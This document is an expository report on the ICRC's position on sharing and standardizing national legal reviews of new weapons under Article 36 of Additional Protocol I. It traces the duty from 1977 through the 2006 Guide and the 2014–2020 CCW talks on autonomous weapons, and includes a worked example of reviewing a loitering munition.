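# The Red Cross position on sharing and standardizing legal reviews of autonomous weapons

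## The duty to review new weapons and the first calls to share reviews, 1977–2003

A legal review of a weapon is a state's own check on whether using it would break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires every state that has joined the Protocol to review new weapons. Most of the relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that limit how parties fight armed conflicts and protect people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization in Geneva, has long urged states to conduct these reviews and share their experience of them. Since 2021 it has also argued that autonomous weapons need new binding rules.

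An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Israel's Iron Dome air defense system is a present-day example. As the international lawyer Buchan explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Iron Dome identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit a populated area, and calculates when it can safely intercept them, given the falling debris. It then makes the final decision to engage and corrects the interceptor's flight if the target changes speed or course. Lavender, which Israel used in its war with Hamas, falls outside the definition because it only marks people as suspected fighters, and human analysts and officers decide whom to attack.

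A call to "share reviews" can refer to a state's review procedures or to its findings. A state that shares its procedures explains who examines weapons, at what stage, on what evidence and with what legal effect. Sharing findings means disclosing what the state concluded about a particular weapon, which may itself be secret. Standardization would require all states to review weapons by the same procedures, tests or criteria. A state could agree to any one of these three and refuse the others.

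### Why states listen to the ICRC

The ICRC, founded in 1863, cannot make law or give orders to states. Its 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* describes it as impartial, neutral and independent, and traces the Geneva Conventions back to its work. Part of its influence comes from the seat governments have given it at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, alongside states party to the Geneva Conventions, the national societies and their federation. *Note from the editor*, in the ICRC's journal, describes the conference as a forum where states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent organizations can take stock and launch new initiatives.

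The ICRC also attends meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the CCW Review Conference's *Final Document* (2001), the parties recognized the "crucial role" of the ICRC and encouraged it to lend its expertise to later meetings. According to the ICRC's *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the organization held informal consultations with governments on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, before preparations for that conference began. The conference set up an expert group on the problem, and states adopted a protocol on it in November 2003. This sequence is consistent with the ICRC being able to put a subject on the agenda, but states might have taken up the problem anyway.

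The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets a single determined state block an outcome. The president of the 2001 conference affirmed that the parties had never taken a decision by vote. They set up Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) to discuss subjects in detail and report back. The 2001 group on explosive remnants of war had to recommend, also by consensus, whether to negotiate a binding instrument. A GGE on autonomous weapons has met since 2017, after informal meetings that began in 2014.

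### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), the ICRC's handbook for governments, explains that the aim is to keep weapons that would be unlawful in every circumstance out of states' arsenals and to restrict the use of those that would be unlawful only in some.

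The four verbs apply the duty to every stage of procurement. A state that designs its own missile has to begin the review while the missile is still under study. A state that buys one also has a duty, even if it has no arms industry, and Lawand and colleagues insist that it cannot simply rely on the seller's legal opinion or another government's evaluation. This limits what sharing can achieve. A buyer can learn a good deal from the producer's review, and perhaps avoid some testing, but it must still reach its own legal conclusion.

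What counts as a weapon, a means or a method is less settled, because the drafters defined none of these terms. The scope is very broad in the handbook extracts in the ICRC's online casebook, covering "non-lethal" weapons, off-the-shelf purchases, existing weapons that have been modified, and unmodified weapons if the state has since joined a treaty that may affect their legality. Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On that reading, Lavender needs a review even though people make the final targeting decisions. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the same software might get a review in one country and none in another. Buchan defines a method as a general way of using a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms, rather than a unit's particular tactics.

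The word "new" also raises the question of when a weapon needs a second review. Buchan would require one after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's obligations under international law. Software that passively defends a state's own networks would need a second review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone that was only made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia plans to go further and review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

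The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which the casebook quotes, limits the review to a weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. For example, a commander can unlawfully aim a precise weapon at civilians, but that does not make the weapon unlawful in itself in the way that poison is.

The reviewer must first apply the Protocol's own rules. These ban weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and methods expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. They also prohibit attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The reviewer must then apply every other rule that binds the state, including its weapons treaties and, where relevant, human rights and environmental law. Two careful governments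 can therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon, even if they agree on how to review it. For example, a party to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines must reject such a mine, whereas a state outside the treaty might approve it with conditions.

Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review, require states to publish the result, or create an outside body to check it. Some delegates to the conference that drafted the Protocol proposed an international committee to assess the legality of weapons, but the final text left that judgment to each state.

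The ICRC and Buchan disagree about how much freedom this leaves states. In *Review of new weapons*, the ICRC accepts that each state chooses its own mechanism, but holds that the obligation "clearly implies" a permanent procedure, mandatory for all arms development and procurement. Buchan finds no such minimum. In Buchan's view, a temporary committee, a single defense ministry official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser could conduct the review, provided that the reviewer has the necessary legal knowledge. Buchan does doubt that a commander would have the technical knowledge to judge a complex AI system. The ICRC's position is easier to defend as a description of what would make reviews reliable than as a reading of the text, which requires a determination but does not specify how states must make it.

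Secrecy makes the problem worse. Governments tend to review weapons in private and classify the results, for security reasons that Buchan considers legitimate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a review was thorough, or whether it happened at all.

### Does the duty bind every state?

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Israel have not. Customary international law may still impose the same duty on them. Custom binds states without a treaty when state practice is widespread, representative and consistent, and states follow it because they believe the law requires it.

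Lawand and colleagues write that the duty "arguably" applies to all states. No state may use an illegal weapon, or use a legal one illegally, so a state that takes this seriously has to find out before it fields a weapon whether it can use it lawfully. They point out that Sweden and the United States set up formal review mechanisms in 1974, three years before the Protocol. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an article published online in the ICRC's journal in 2017, goes further and treats Article 36 as "not new law", only a written version of the customary duty to carry out obligations in good faith. The argument shows convincingly why a prudent state would hold reviews, but it is harder to establish whether a state that holds none has already broken the law before it uses any unlawful weapon.

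Buchan tests the claim against the usual requirements for custom and meets a problem that lawyers call the Baxter paradox. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few states are left outside it whose behavior could show that a parallel custom exists. Courts have sometimes avoided this problem by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and the evidence is stronger if the same rule appears in successive treaties. Buchan counts two, Additional Protocol I and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868.

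The 1868 text is weak support, however. Its parties renounced small explosive projectiles and reserved the right to reach an understanding later about future improvements in armaments. This envisages joint talks between governments but does not require each government to examine its own weapons.

State practice since 1977 is even weaker. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, so a large majority of the Protocol's parties probably do not comply. Israel and the United States are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct them. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel told a CCW meeting in 2016 that reviews are the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them an obligation.

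The ICRC also argues that states must conduct legal reviews regardless of Article 36, because Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges them "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees that a state must check weapons before fielding them if it is to keep its forces from breaking the law, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It begins shortly before a weapon enters service, not at the study stage, and covers only IHL rather than all the international law that binds the state. Common Article 1 is probably the strongest basis for telling the United States or Israel that reviews are compulsory, but it gives other states no clear right to learn the results.

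### The first calls to share

The earliest basis for sharing is half a sentence in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol. As Lawand and colleagues quote it, Article 36 implies a duty to establish internal procedures for deciding whether a weapon is lawful, and other parties to the Protocol "can ask to be informed on this point". This seems to mean that states may ask about one another's procedures, but not that they are entitled to a verdict on a particular weapon. The right to ask is also of little use unless the other state has a duty to answer, which Lawand and colleagues later drew from Article 84 of the Protocol. The commentary is the ICRC's interpretation, and states did not negotiate it.

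Governments took up the subject in 1999 at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which adopted a plan of action for the next four years. The plan, set out in *27th International Conference 1999* (1999), encouraged states without review mechanisms to set them up, and to apply them to weapons already in their inventories as well as to new ones. It also encouraged states to promote, "wherever possible", exchange of information and transparency about their "mechanisms, procedures and evaluations". An evaluation is a finding, so on its face the text covered what a state decides about its weapons as well as how it reviews them. However, the words "encouraged" and "wherever possible" left every government free to decline.

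The plan also cautiously addressed a common test. The ICRC had presented a report from its SIrUS project, named for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The Protocol prohibits weapons that by their nature cause such harm. States agreed only that they and the ICRC might consult on review mechanisms and analyze how far the report could help.

The subject reached the CCW two years later, when the 2001 Review Conference, attended by 65 states parties, adopted a declaration urging states that did not already review new weapons to do so. The declaration also recalled "the obligation" to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, in words that closely follow Article 36. Israel and the United States were both present, and the conference adopted the declaration by consensus. A supporter of the customary duty could cite this as evidence. But the word "urge" is hard to reconcile with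 an existing universal obligation, and the later American denial of such a duty is far more explicit than the declaration. The declaration does not mention the exchange of reviews.

In December 2003 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in its *Resolutions* (2003), gave the ICRC the job of facilitating "the voluntary exchange of experience on review procedures" and organizing a training workshop for states without such procedures. States that already had them were to cooperate with the ICRC. The conference urged parties to the Protocol to establish reviews and asked other states to consider doing so. It said reviews should draw on military, legal, environmental and health expertise. Canada and Denmark pledged to re-examine their own procedures.

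The version that states adopted in 2003 assigned responsibility for sharing, which the 1999 plan had not done, but its scope was narrower. It was about procedures, and the passage no longer mentioned "evaluations" or "transparency" and now included the word "voluntary". It is unclear from the wording alone whether governments had objected to disclosing findings or the drafters simply preferred a task that the ICRC could carry out.

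In a 2007 report on what members of the conference had done since 2003, the ICRC cautioned that the picture was partial because only a limited number of states had sent in questionnaires. Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that six states had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review mechanisms: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons under defense ministry instructions, but did not release the instructions.

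## The 2006 Guide: how to review a weapon and what to disclose

The ICRC drew on the documents from those six states for its Guide, which it published in January 2006 and revised that November. Work on the Guide dates back to January 2001, when the ICRC hosted experts at Jongny, Switzerland, to discuss legal reviews and the SIrUS project. Lawand and colleagues report that government experts from ten countries later commented on drafts.

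Commenting on a draft does not commit a government to anything, and the ICRC describes the Guide as "not a definitive statement" of how to review weapons. The Guide combines the ICRC's interpretation of the law with the practice of states that already had review procedures. Lawand and colleagues used only published procedures, so they describe the practice of the few governments most willing to discuss it. States that review weapons in secret may use quite different procedures.

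### From the law to the decision

A reviewer starts with rules on particular weapons. The Guide lists treaties from the 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles to the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, and adds customary rules from a 2005 ICRC study, such as the bans on poison and on lasers designed to blind. If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to general rules, such as those on unnecessary suffering and excessive harm to civilians. If no treaty or customary rule applies, the reviewer considers the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice affirmed in 1996 that the clause is customary law. Lawand and colleagues give no test for what public conscience forbids, so much of this step depends on the individual reviewer's judgment.

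Some of the general rules seem to be for commanders to apply in battle. Whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm depends on where the target is and who is nearby, which a commander knows but a reviewer in a ministry does not. The Guide says the reviewer should instead ask whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations. For example, forces may find it hard to lawfully use a bomb with a very wide destructive radius against targets in a town. The reviewer could still approve the bomb, with conditions written into the rules of engagement.

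Britain and Norway also try to consider law likely to bind them soon, because a weapon that becomes illegal shortly after purchase is a waste of money.

The reviewer then needs evidence, and Lawand and colleagues ask for a full technical description of the weapon, its intended targets, and how it destroys or injures. Its accuracy, its failure rate, the area it covers and any danger to civilians that remains after its military purpose is over help show whether it is indiscriminate. The list has no separate entry for software that selects targets, although the entry on the accuracy and reliability of "the targeting mechanism" would partly cover it.

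The medical questions concern the size of the wound, the likely death rate, and any disability or disfigurement specific to the design. If a weapon injures by some means other than explosive or projectile force, the reviewer should also ask whether it could permanently alter victims' minds or bodies, and whether doctors would recognize the injury and be able to treat it under field conditions. The experts at Jongny had wanted particularly rigorous reviews of such weapons. To reach a legal conclusion, the reviewer must also weigh the injury against the weapon's military purpose. The ICRC's 2005 study found that states disagree about how to do this, and that some also ask whether an alternative weapon is available. The reviewer also asks how long any environmental damage would last, whether it is reversible, and how it would affect civilians.

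No lawyer can answer all of this alone, so the Guide repeats the 2003 conference's call for a mix of experts. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave the work to committees. Sweden's committee included weapons researchers and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. Australia and the United States each made a single official responsible. The Australian instruction requires defense agencies to give the official technical guidance and assessments of a weapon's effects, including medical evidence, while the American official can choose whether to consult medical officers and other experts.

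A state that makes its own weapons should review them at the design stage, again as prototypes emerge, and in any case before it signs a production contract. Starting early is also cheaper than discovering after years of development that a weapon is unusable. Procurement officials should have to notify the reviewer. In Norway and Sweden, the reviewer can also open a review without being notified. Lawand and colleagues want the reviewer to be able to order tests, as the US Army's chief lawyer can when he requires experiments on the wounds a weapon causes.

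If a committee conducts the review, it should aim for consensus and otherwise decide by a vote or leave the decision to the chair. It can approve the weapon, reject it, require design changes, or limit its use. The Guide also recommends keeping an archive of past decisions, which helps reviewers be consistent and saves work when they assess a modified version of an old weapon. Australia keeps a formal register with a copy of every review.

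It is not entirely clear what a state must do after a review finds a weapon unlawful. Lawand and colleagues argue that if the law binding the state prohibits a weapon, development or acquisition should stop "as a matter of law". Dienelt (2018), in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, reads Article 36 as an obligation of conduct, meaning that the state must make the determination but the article does not prescribe what to do next. Dienelt's reading is closer to the text. The ban on using the weapon comes from other rules, and unless one of them also bans possession, a state could in principle keep a weapon it may never lawfully use. It is hard to see a legitimate reason to buy such a weapon, though, which is presumably why the ICRC treats it as obvious that the state should stop.

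### Bought and modified weapons

A state buying a weapon must conduct its own review because Article 36 requires one of each state separately. Whether a weapon is "new" depends on the state acquiring it, so a missile that other countries have used for decades is still new to an army buying it for the first time.

There are also good practical reasons for this rule. The seller wants to make the sale, and the buyer may have joined treaties that the producer has not, or may plan to use the weapon in cities when the producer assessed it for open country. Dienelt notes that Article 36 does not require a producing state to stop exporting a weapon that has failed its review, so a weapon being on sale is not evidence that anyone has found it lawful.

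Lawand and colleagues tell buyers to get all relevant data from the vendor and to finish the review before signing the purchase agreement. This is sound advice, but a small state without test ranges or weapons laboratories has few ways to check what the vendor provides. Such a state would gain the most from seeing another government's findings and the tests behind them.

A modified weapon needs a review even if troops make the change in the field, a case the Australian instruction expressly covers. New evidence about a weapon's performance or effects should also reopen its review, even if the weapon is unchanged and already in service.

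National rules differ on when a weapon must be reviewed again. Belgium's order sends a weapon back to the committee if there is "new relevant information", while Norway's directive calls for a reassessment if circumstances "change significantly". If a shell had a higher dud rate in combat than in tests, the Belgian committee would have to look at it again, but in Norway somebody would first have to decide that the difference was significant.

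### Who gets to see the findings

Section 2.5.2 of the Guide contains the ICRC's position on disclosure, which treats findings and procedures very differently. Lawand and colleagues state that a country has no obligation to publish its substantive findings or share them with other states. Each government decides who may see all or part of its records, and they expect the decision to depend partly on whether the weapon itself is confidential.

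The Guide then suggests factors a government could consider, all of which favor openness. Two are the value of transparency between departments and towards outside experts and the public, and the value of sharing experience with other states. The most important is the duty to ensure respect for IHL, which the Guide considers particularly relevant when a review finds that using the weapon would break the law. If one government discovers that a weapon on the export market is unlawful and says nothing, other states may buy and use it. That is a strong argument for at least warning them, which need not reveal anything about the government's own arsenal. The Guide does not call for such a warning, and only lists the duty among things that "could be taken into account".

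At least four of the six states had laws on public access to information that applied to review decisions, namely Australia, Belgium, Sweden and the United States. All such laws have exemptions, including for information that affects national security, so it is unclear from the laws alone how many reviews people outside government could read. An agreement to share would therefore be more useful to a foreign government that wants to know what a review found. The Guide cites a 2001 presentation by the US military lawyer W. Hays Parks for the claim that most American review reports are unclassified and open to the public under the Freedom of Information Act. But Dienelt cites a later article in which Parks says the act does not cover these reviews because they are documents prepared before a decision. Dienelt also lists Australia, along with Norway, as a country that keeps the outcome confidential.

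### Does Article 84 require states to share their procedures?

The Guide is much firmer on procedures. Lawand and colleagues write that a party to Additional Protocol I "would be required" to share its review procedures with the other parties, citing Article 84. That article obliges parties to send one another, as soon as possible, their official translations of the Protocol and the "laws and regulations which they may adopt to ensure its application". They must send these through the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official records.

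Article 84 of Additional Protocol I sets out a general duty to exchange the laws that implement the treaty, and its drafters were not thinking specifically of weapons. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the treaty's full text, titles the article "Rules of application" and places it among general provisions on carrying out the treaty, next to the one on teaching its contents. The ICRC's *Translation*, an entry in its online casebook, lists counterparts in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The question is whether a defense ministry's internal instruction counts as an implementing law.

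Sweden is the straightforward case, because its government created the review by an ordinance in the national code of statutes. The other five states used instructions, directives or orders from their defense ministries. One of them, the United States, is not a party to the Protocol and has no obligations under Article 84, although its rules were among the most fully documented.

The best argument for the ICRC's reading is the provision's purpose. An instruction that sets up an Article 36 review exists to apply the Protocol and may bind officials as firmly as a published regulation. If only formal legislation counted, a government could avoid the duty by issuing a different kind of document.

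The wording of Article 84 gives weaker support for a duty to share review procedures. It mentions only laws and regulations, while the Guide's heading on how to establish a review lists legislation, regulation, administrative order, instruction and guidelines as separate options. The Guide is also inconsistent about how strong the duty is. One passage says other parties "may ask to be informed" about the procedure, which is weaker than a duty to send it unprompted. State practice does not support the stronger duty either. France and the United Kingdom, both now parties to the Protocol, had not released their instructions, and the Guide records this without suggesting that they were in breach. Britain's published military manual does mention its procedure. At a 2003 conference, governments described the exchange of experience on procedures as "voluntary", which is an odd word to choose if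 everyone thought the duty already existed. It does not rule out a duty between parties to the Protocol, since the conference included other states and experience covers more than legal texts.

The ICRC's reading is therefore reasonable for binding rules, whatever a ministry calls them, and doubtful for informal guidance. Security is not a convincing reason to withhold the rules. Dienelt reports that Germany disclosed its internal regulation on weapons reviews in 2016, in reply to a question from a member of parliament. Even if a state fully complied with Article 84, other states would receive its rules but would not learn how many weapons it had reviewed, how good the evidence was, or whether the reviewer had ever rejected a weapon.

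### How far the Guide standardizes reviews

The Guide, by Lawand and colleagues, gives every state the same questions to answer and sets minimum standards for a review. The review should be a formal, standing procedure that begins early, draws on several disciplines, and is impartial. Whoever conducts it must know IHL thoroughly. The Guide accepts reviews conducted by a committee or a single official, established by government ordinance or ministry order, and with or without an appeal.

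There is a good case for leaving these choices open. A small country that imports its weapons does not need separate reviewers for its army, navy and air force, as the United States has. If the defense ministry does the review, conditions on use are more likely to reach the troops, because the same ministry issues the instructions for handling weapons. States might also have rejected a stricter model. Dienelt describes a proposal from the negotiations on the Protocol for a committee of 31 states that would recommend, by majority vote, bans or restrictions on particular weapons. Others proposed an independent institution that would only gather facts about weapons. Opponents objected that such ideas implied disarmament, and the treaty included neither body.

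Because the Guide is flexible, two states can both follow it and mean different things by a passed review. Australia's definition of a weapon expressly includes targeting devices, while Belgium's does not mention them. The threshold for approval also varies. Dienelt reads Article 36 as allowing a weapon if it has even one lawful use, but the German regulation calls for enough scenarios in which a lawful use would also be militarily sensible and operationally possible. A weapon with a single, rather contrived lawful use could therefore fail in Germany and pass in a country that follows Dienelt's reading, even if both had the same treaty obligations, asked the same questions and got identical test results, because they would disagree about which answers are good enough.

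The ICRC could have recommended firmer rules on a few points, such as compulsory medical evidence and a stated threshold for approval, without telling governments what kind of committee to set up. It hoped instead that the Guide would significantly increase the number of states with reviews. Switzerland established a review process in 2007 and the Netherlands re-established its committee the same year, though it is unclear whether the Guide influenced either decision. By 2018, thirteen states had publicly confirmed that they conducted reviews, according to Dienelt, who also cites a 2002 list that already included nine.

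## Reviews of autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks, 2014–2020

The 2006 Guide tells reviewers to collect figures on a weapon's accuracy and failure rate. Such figures stay useful for years for an artillery shell. Soft ground or long storage may raise the dud rate, but engineers can test for these effects. An autonomous weapon reacts to whatever its sensors detect, so it can perform well on a test range and badly in a street, for reasons nobody anticipated. The CCW states that began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 therefore faced a problem that the Guide had barely addressed.

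### Why an autonomous weapon is hard to review

In June 2018 the ICRC met independent experts in robotics and AI to draw lessons for weapons from civilian systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots. It gave its conclusions to the GGE in August 2019. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, meaning how often a system fails, from predictability, meaning how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular circumstance. A weapon that rarely fails can still act in ways that the people who launched it did not expect.

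Even the simplest autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings trigger the strike, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from large numbers of examples, adds uncertainty about how the system reaches its output. The ICRC notes that image-recognition software does not understand meaning or context and makes mistakes that a person never would. An enemy can also trick it.

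Tests cover only a sample of situations, so it matters to a reviewer whether a failure can be explained. If a shell fails to explode, an engineer can usually trace the fault to a part and work out when it will recur. If image-recognition software mistakes a bus for an armored vehicle, there may be no explanation, and the reviewer can't tell which other vehicles would cause the same error. Buchan also sees this "black box" problem as an obstacle to relying on test results.

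A state can make the outcome more predictable by limiting the weapon's task, its surroundings, the area it covers and how long it operates. It can also have an operator supervise the weapon, but the operator needs to understand the situation and have enough time and a working way to intervene. People also tend to trust automated systems too much. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. The experts did not necessarily share this conclusion, which the ICRC based on civilian experience and technical reasoning rather than weapons trials. The advice to limit where and how long a weapon operates is more reliable because it applies whatever software the weapon uses.

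Software can also change after a reviewer has approved it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will behave in its expected use. If machine learning or anything else alters how the weapon selects or engages targets, the state must review it again. This is workable if the software stays fixed between updates, because each update is an obvious time for a new review. It is much harder to apply to a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because there may be no clear point at which to review it again.

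### A worked example

In an invented case, a state wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until its software recognizes a target, then dives into the target. The manufacturer designed it to attack armored vehicles. The software misidentifies 1 object in 200 in desert trials and 1 in 20 in trials in a town.

The reviewer finds no treaty that specifically bans the munition, and so checks it against the general rules: whether troops can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The answers depend on where the state expects to use it, which in this case is in both deserts and towns.

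The error rate is ten times higher in the town, and the town also has more objects to misidentify, which makes the practical difference even larger. If the munition examines 4 objects on a flight over the desert and 40 on a flight over the town, and each error is independent, the chance of at least one mistake per flight is about 2% in the desert and 87% in the town. Real errors would probably cluster, because software that mistakes one bus for an armored vehicle is likely to mistake every bus of that model. Flights over a town that runs a fleet of those buses could therefore be far more dangerous than the average suggests.

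The reviewer should also ask for a separate rate for each kind of mistake, because a single error rate hides their different consequences. If the software mistakes a tank for a truck, the munition misses a target, but if it mistakes a truck for a tank, the munition may kill the driver.

Even a reviewer with perfect data would find no rule of IHL that states how many errors are too many. The ICRC (2019) told the GGE on 27 March 2019 that existing rules do not fully answer how much unpredictability is tolerable, among other questions. A cautious reviewer might approve the munition for desert areas without civilians, limit its flight time and search area, require an operator who can call off the attack, and prohibit its use in towns. Another competent reviewer might allow its use in an evacuated town.

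The manufacturer then sends a software update that helps the munition recognize vehicles under camouflage nets. The update might also make it more likely to attack a market stall under a tarpaulin. Because the update changes how the munition selects targets, the state has to review the munition again, and the old error rates no longer apply. To be 95% confident that the new desert rate is below 1 in 200, engineers would have to test about 600 representative objects without a mistake. They would need further trials to estimate the rate in the town. A defense ministry that receives several updates a year might therefore be tempted to call most of them minor.

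Suppose a second state is considering the same munition. If the first state shares only its review procedures, the second learns that the reviewer requires trials in every expected environment and reopens the review after changes to the targeting software. It could adopt both rules, but it would not learn that this munition performed poorly in a town.

If the first state shares its findings, the second learns about the 1-in-20 error rate and the prohibition on use in towns. It still has to ask which version of the software the figures apply to and whether its own towns are like the one in the trials.

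Common test standards would require both states to use a similar mix of objects, count mistakes in the same way and test enough objects to get a meaningful result. The second state could then compare this munition with a competitor's. But the standards would not determine how many errors the law allows, and a manufacturer might tune its software to the standard test without improving how it performs in a real town.

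### What the ICRC told the CCW

The ICRC presented its views on legal reviews to the informal CCW meeting of April 2016. Throughout this period, according to its *Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), the ICRC urged states without standing procedures to set them up and to make their reviews rigorous and multidisciplinary.

In a paper that month, the advocacy group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, pointed out that states could describe their review processes and still keep their findings secret. The group wanted more attention to what reviews concluded about relevant systems, so that states could agree on what was permissible. In the invented case, this would mean discussing the 1-in-20 error rate as well as who sits on the review committee.

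The ICRC spoke to the GGE about reviews again in August 2018, and in November it submitted a paper to the CCW parties on human control. It connected the two subjects in a statement on 27 March 2019. The GGE was considering four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, guidelines or codes of conduct, and better implementation of existing law, including through national reviews. The ICRC said that states could combine these options, and that all of them required a common understanding of the type and degree of human control needed in practice.

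Two states could exchange all their documents on review procedures and still reach opposite conclusions about the same munition if they disagree about how much human control is needed. One might believe that an operator must be able to stop every strike, while the other might think it is enough for a commander to choose the area and launch the weapon. An agreed standard of human control would do more to align their decisions than identical review committees would.

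The ICRC called for "greater transparency" in how states interpret and apply the duty to review new technologies, which would help to identify good practices and assist other states, particularly with autonomous weapons. This went somewhat further than the 2003 conference's "exchange of experience on review procedures", because a state that explains how it applied the law to machine learning reveals some of its legal reasoning. The ICRC did not ask states to publish their conclusions about particular weapons, which is consistent with the Guide's position that they have no duty to do so. It also told the GGE that reviews could not replace internationally agreed limits.

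### What states proposed

The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper, *Weapons Review Mechanisms*, to the GGE in 2017. It appears in the document archive of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Argentina submitted a paper on strengthening reviews in April 2018, and Australia submitted an account of its own review process that August. The United States also submitted papers in 2018, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, but they covered the technology's humanitarian benefits and human-machine interaction.

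Argentina made the clearest proposal for standardization. Its concern was with countries that import their weapons, because it argued that their reviews tended to lack the technical and scientific elements of reviews in countries that develop them. Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2019) called for "some standardization of a more universal nature". It suggested starting with a compendium of good national practices for reviewing acquired weapons, and comparing these practices with reviews of weapons that a state studies, develops or adopts. Like the ICRC, it cited Article 84 of the Protocol in support of exchange.

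The questionnaire asked states under what legal instrument they conducted reviews, who sat on the reviewing body, and whether its decisions were binding or open to appeal. It also asked whether reviewers considered human rights law and the Martens clause, and whether states that bought weapons took account of another country's review and ran their own tests. Almost all the questions concerned procedures. The main exception was whether the state had ever rejected an acquisition. A government could answer this without naming the weapon, and a "yes" would be some evidence that its reviews had consequences.

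Argentina's questions would have helped to compare institutions, but they hardly addressed the problems the GGE had met to discuss. None mentioned autonomy, software or repeat reviews after a modification, so two states could have given identical answers even if one retested its loitering munitions after every update and the other never did.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had already addressed testing more directly in its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which it adopted by consensus. The report called for verification and certification procedures that cover "all likely or intended use scenarios". On that basis, the buyer of the invented munition should test it in the town as well as the desert. The report also said that states should share their experience of applying such procedures. But it asked for the procedures only "where feasible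 and appropriate", and it made sharing subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A state could therefore withhold the figures another government would most want to see and still act consistently with the report.

It is harder to establish which states resisted exchange, because the GGE's conclusions do not name them. The exceptions for security and commercial secrets show which interests delegations wanted to protect, but not which delegations insisted on the exceptions. Buchan, citing the chair's summary of the 2020 discussions, reports that the United States denied that Article 36 is customary law. That position would not prevent the United States from sharing its procedures voluntarily, but it makes a universal standard based on Article 36 difficult to negotiate.

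In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, while others argued that existing IHL was enough. Governments that wanted a treaty had a different reason to be wary of sharing good practice, since it could easily become the modest alternative that postponed a treaty. Argentina seems to have anticipated this worry, because it described its proposal as complementary to a treaty or a political declaration.

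The GGE did agree on a principle about reviews in 2018, and the CCW parties included it as letter (e) in their 2019 list of guiding principles. The principle closely follows Article 36. Under it, a "determination must be made", in line with states' obligations under international law, on whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful.

The 2018 principle on weapons reviews refers to states' own obligations and, unlike Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, does not mention the Protocol. This wording probably made the principle easier for the United States and Israel to accept, but it also makes the principle weak evidence that they have the same duty as the Protocol's parties. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts also affirmed its 2018 principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principle on reviews does not specify how to test a weapon,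 and it contains no request for states to share anything.

The body of the 2018 report is more specific about repeat reviews, calling for one "as applicable" if a modification significantly changes how forces use an existing weapon. The camouflage update might not meet that test, since troops would use the munition as before even though it would select different targets. The ICRC's later test fits software better, since it depends on whether the change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets.

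### The ICRC's own exchanges and the delayed Guide

Much of the practical work took place outside the CCW. In 2015 the British Red Cross and the United Kingdom jointly pledged to promote effective reviews and the sharing of best practice, and in October 2016 the ICRC spoke at the British defense ministry's annual forum on weapons reviews. Denmark's defense ministry asked the Danish Red Cross to advise on a model procedure. The Danish and Finnish societies then began organizing a symposium where Nordic officials could learn from countries with established reviews, including Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For a government setting up its first review, such help is probably more useful than a resolution. Still, the ICRC described overall progress on Article 36 in 2017 as slow.

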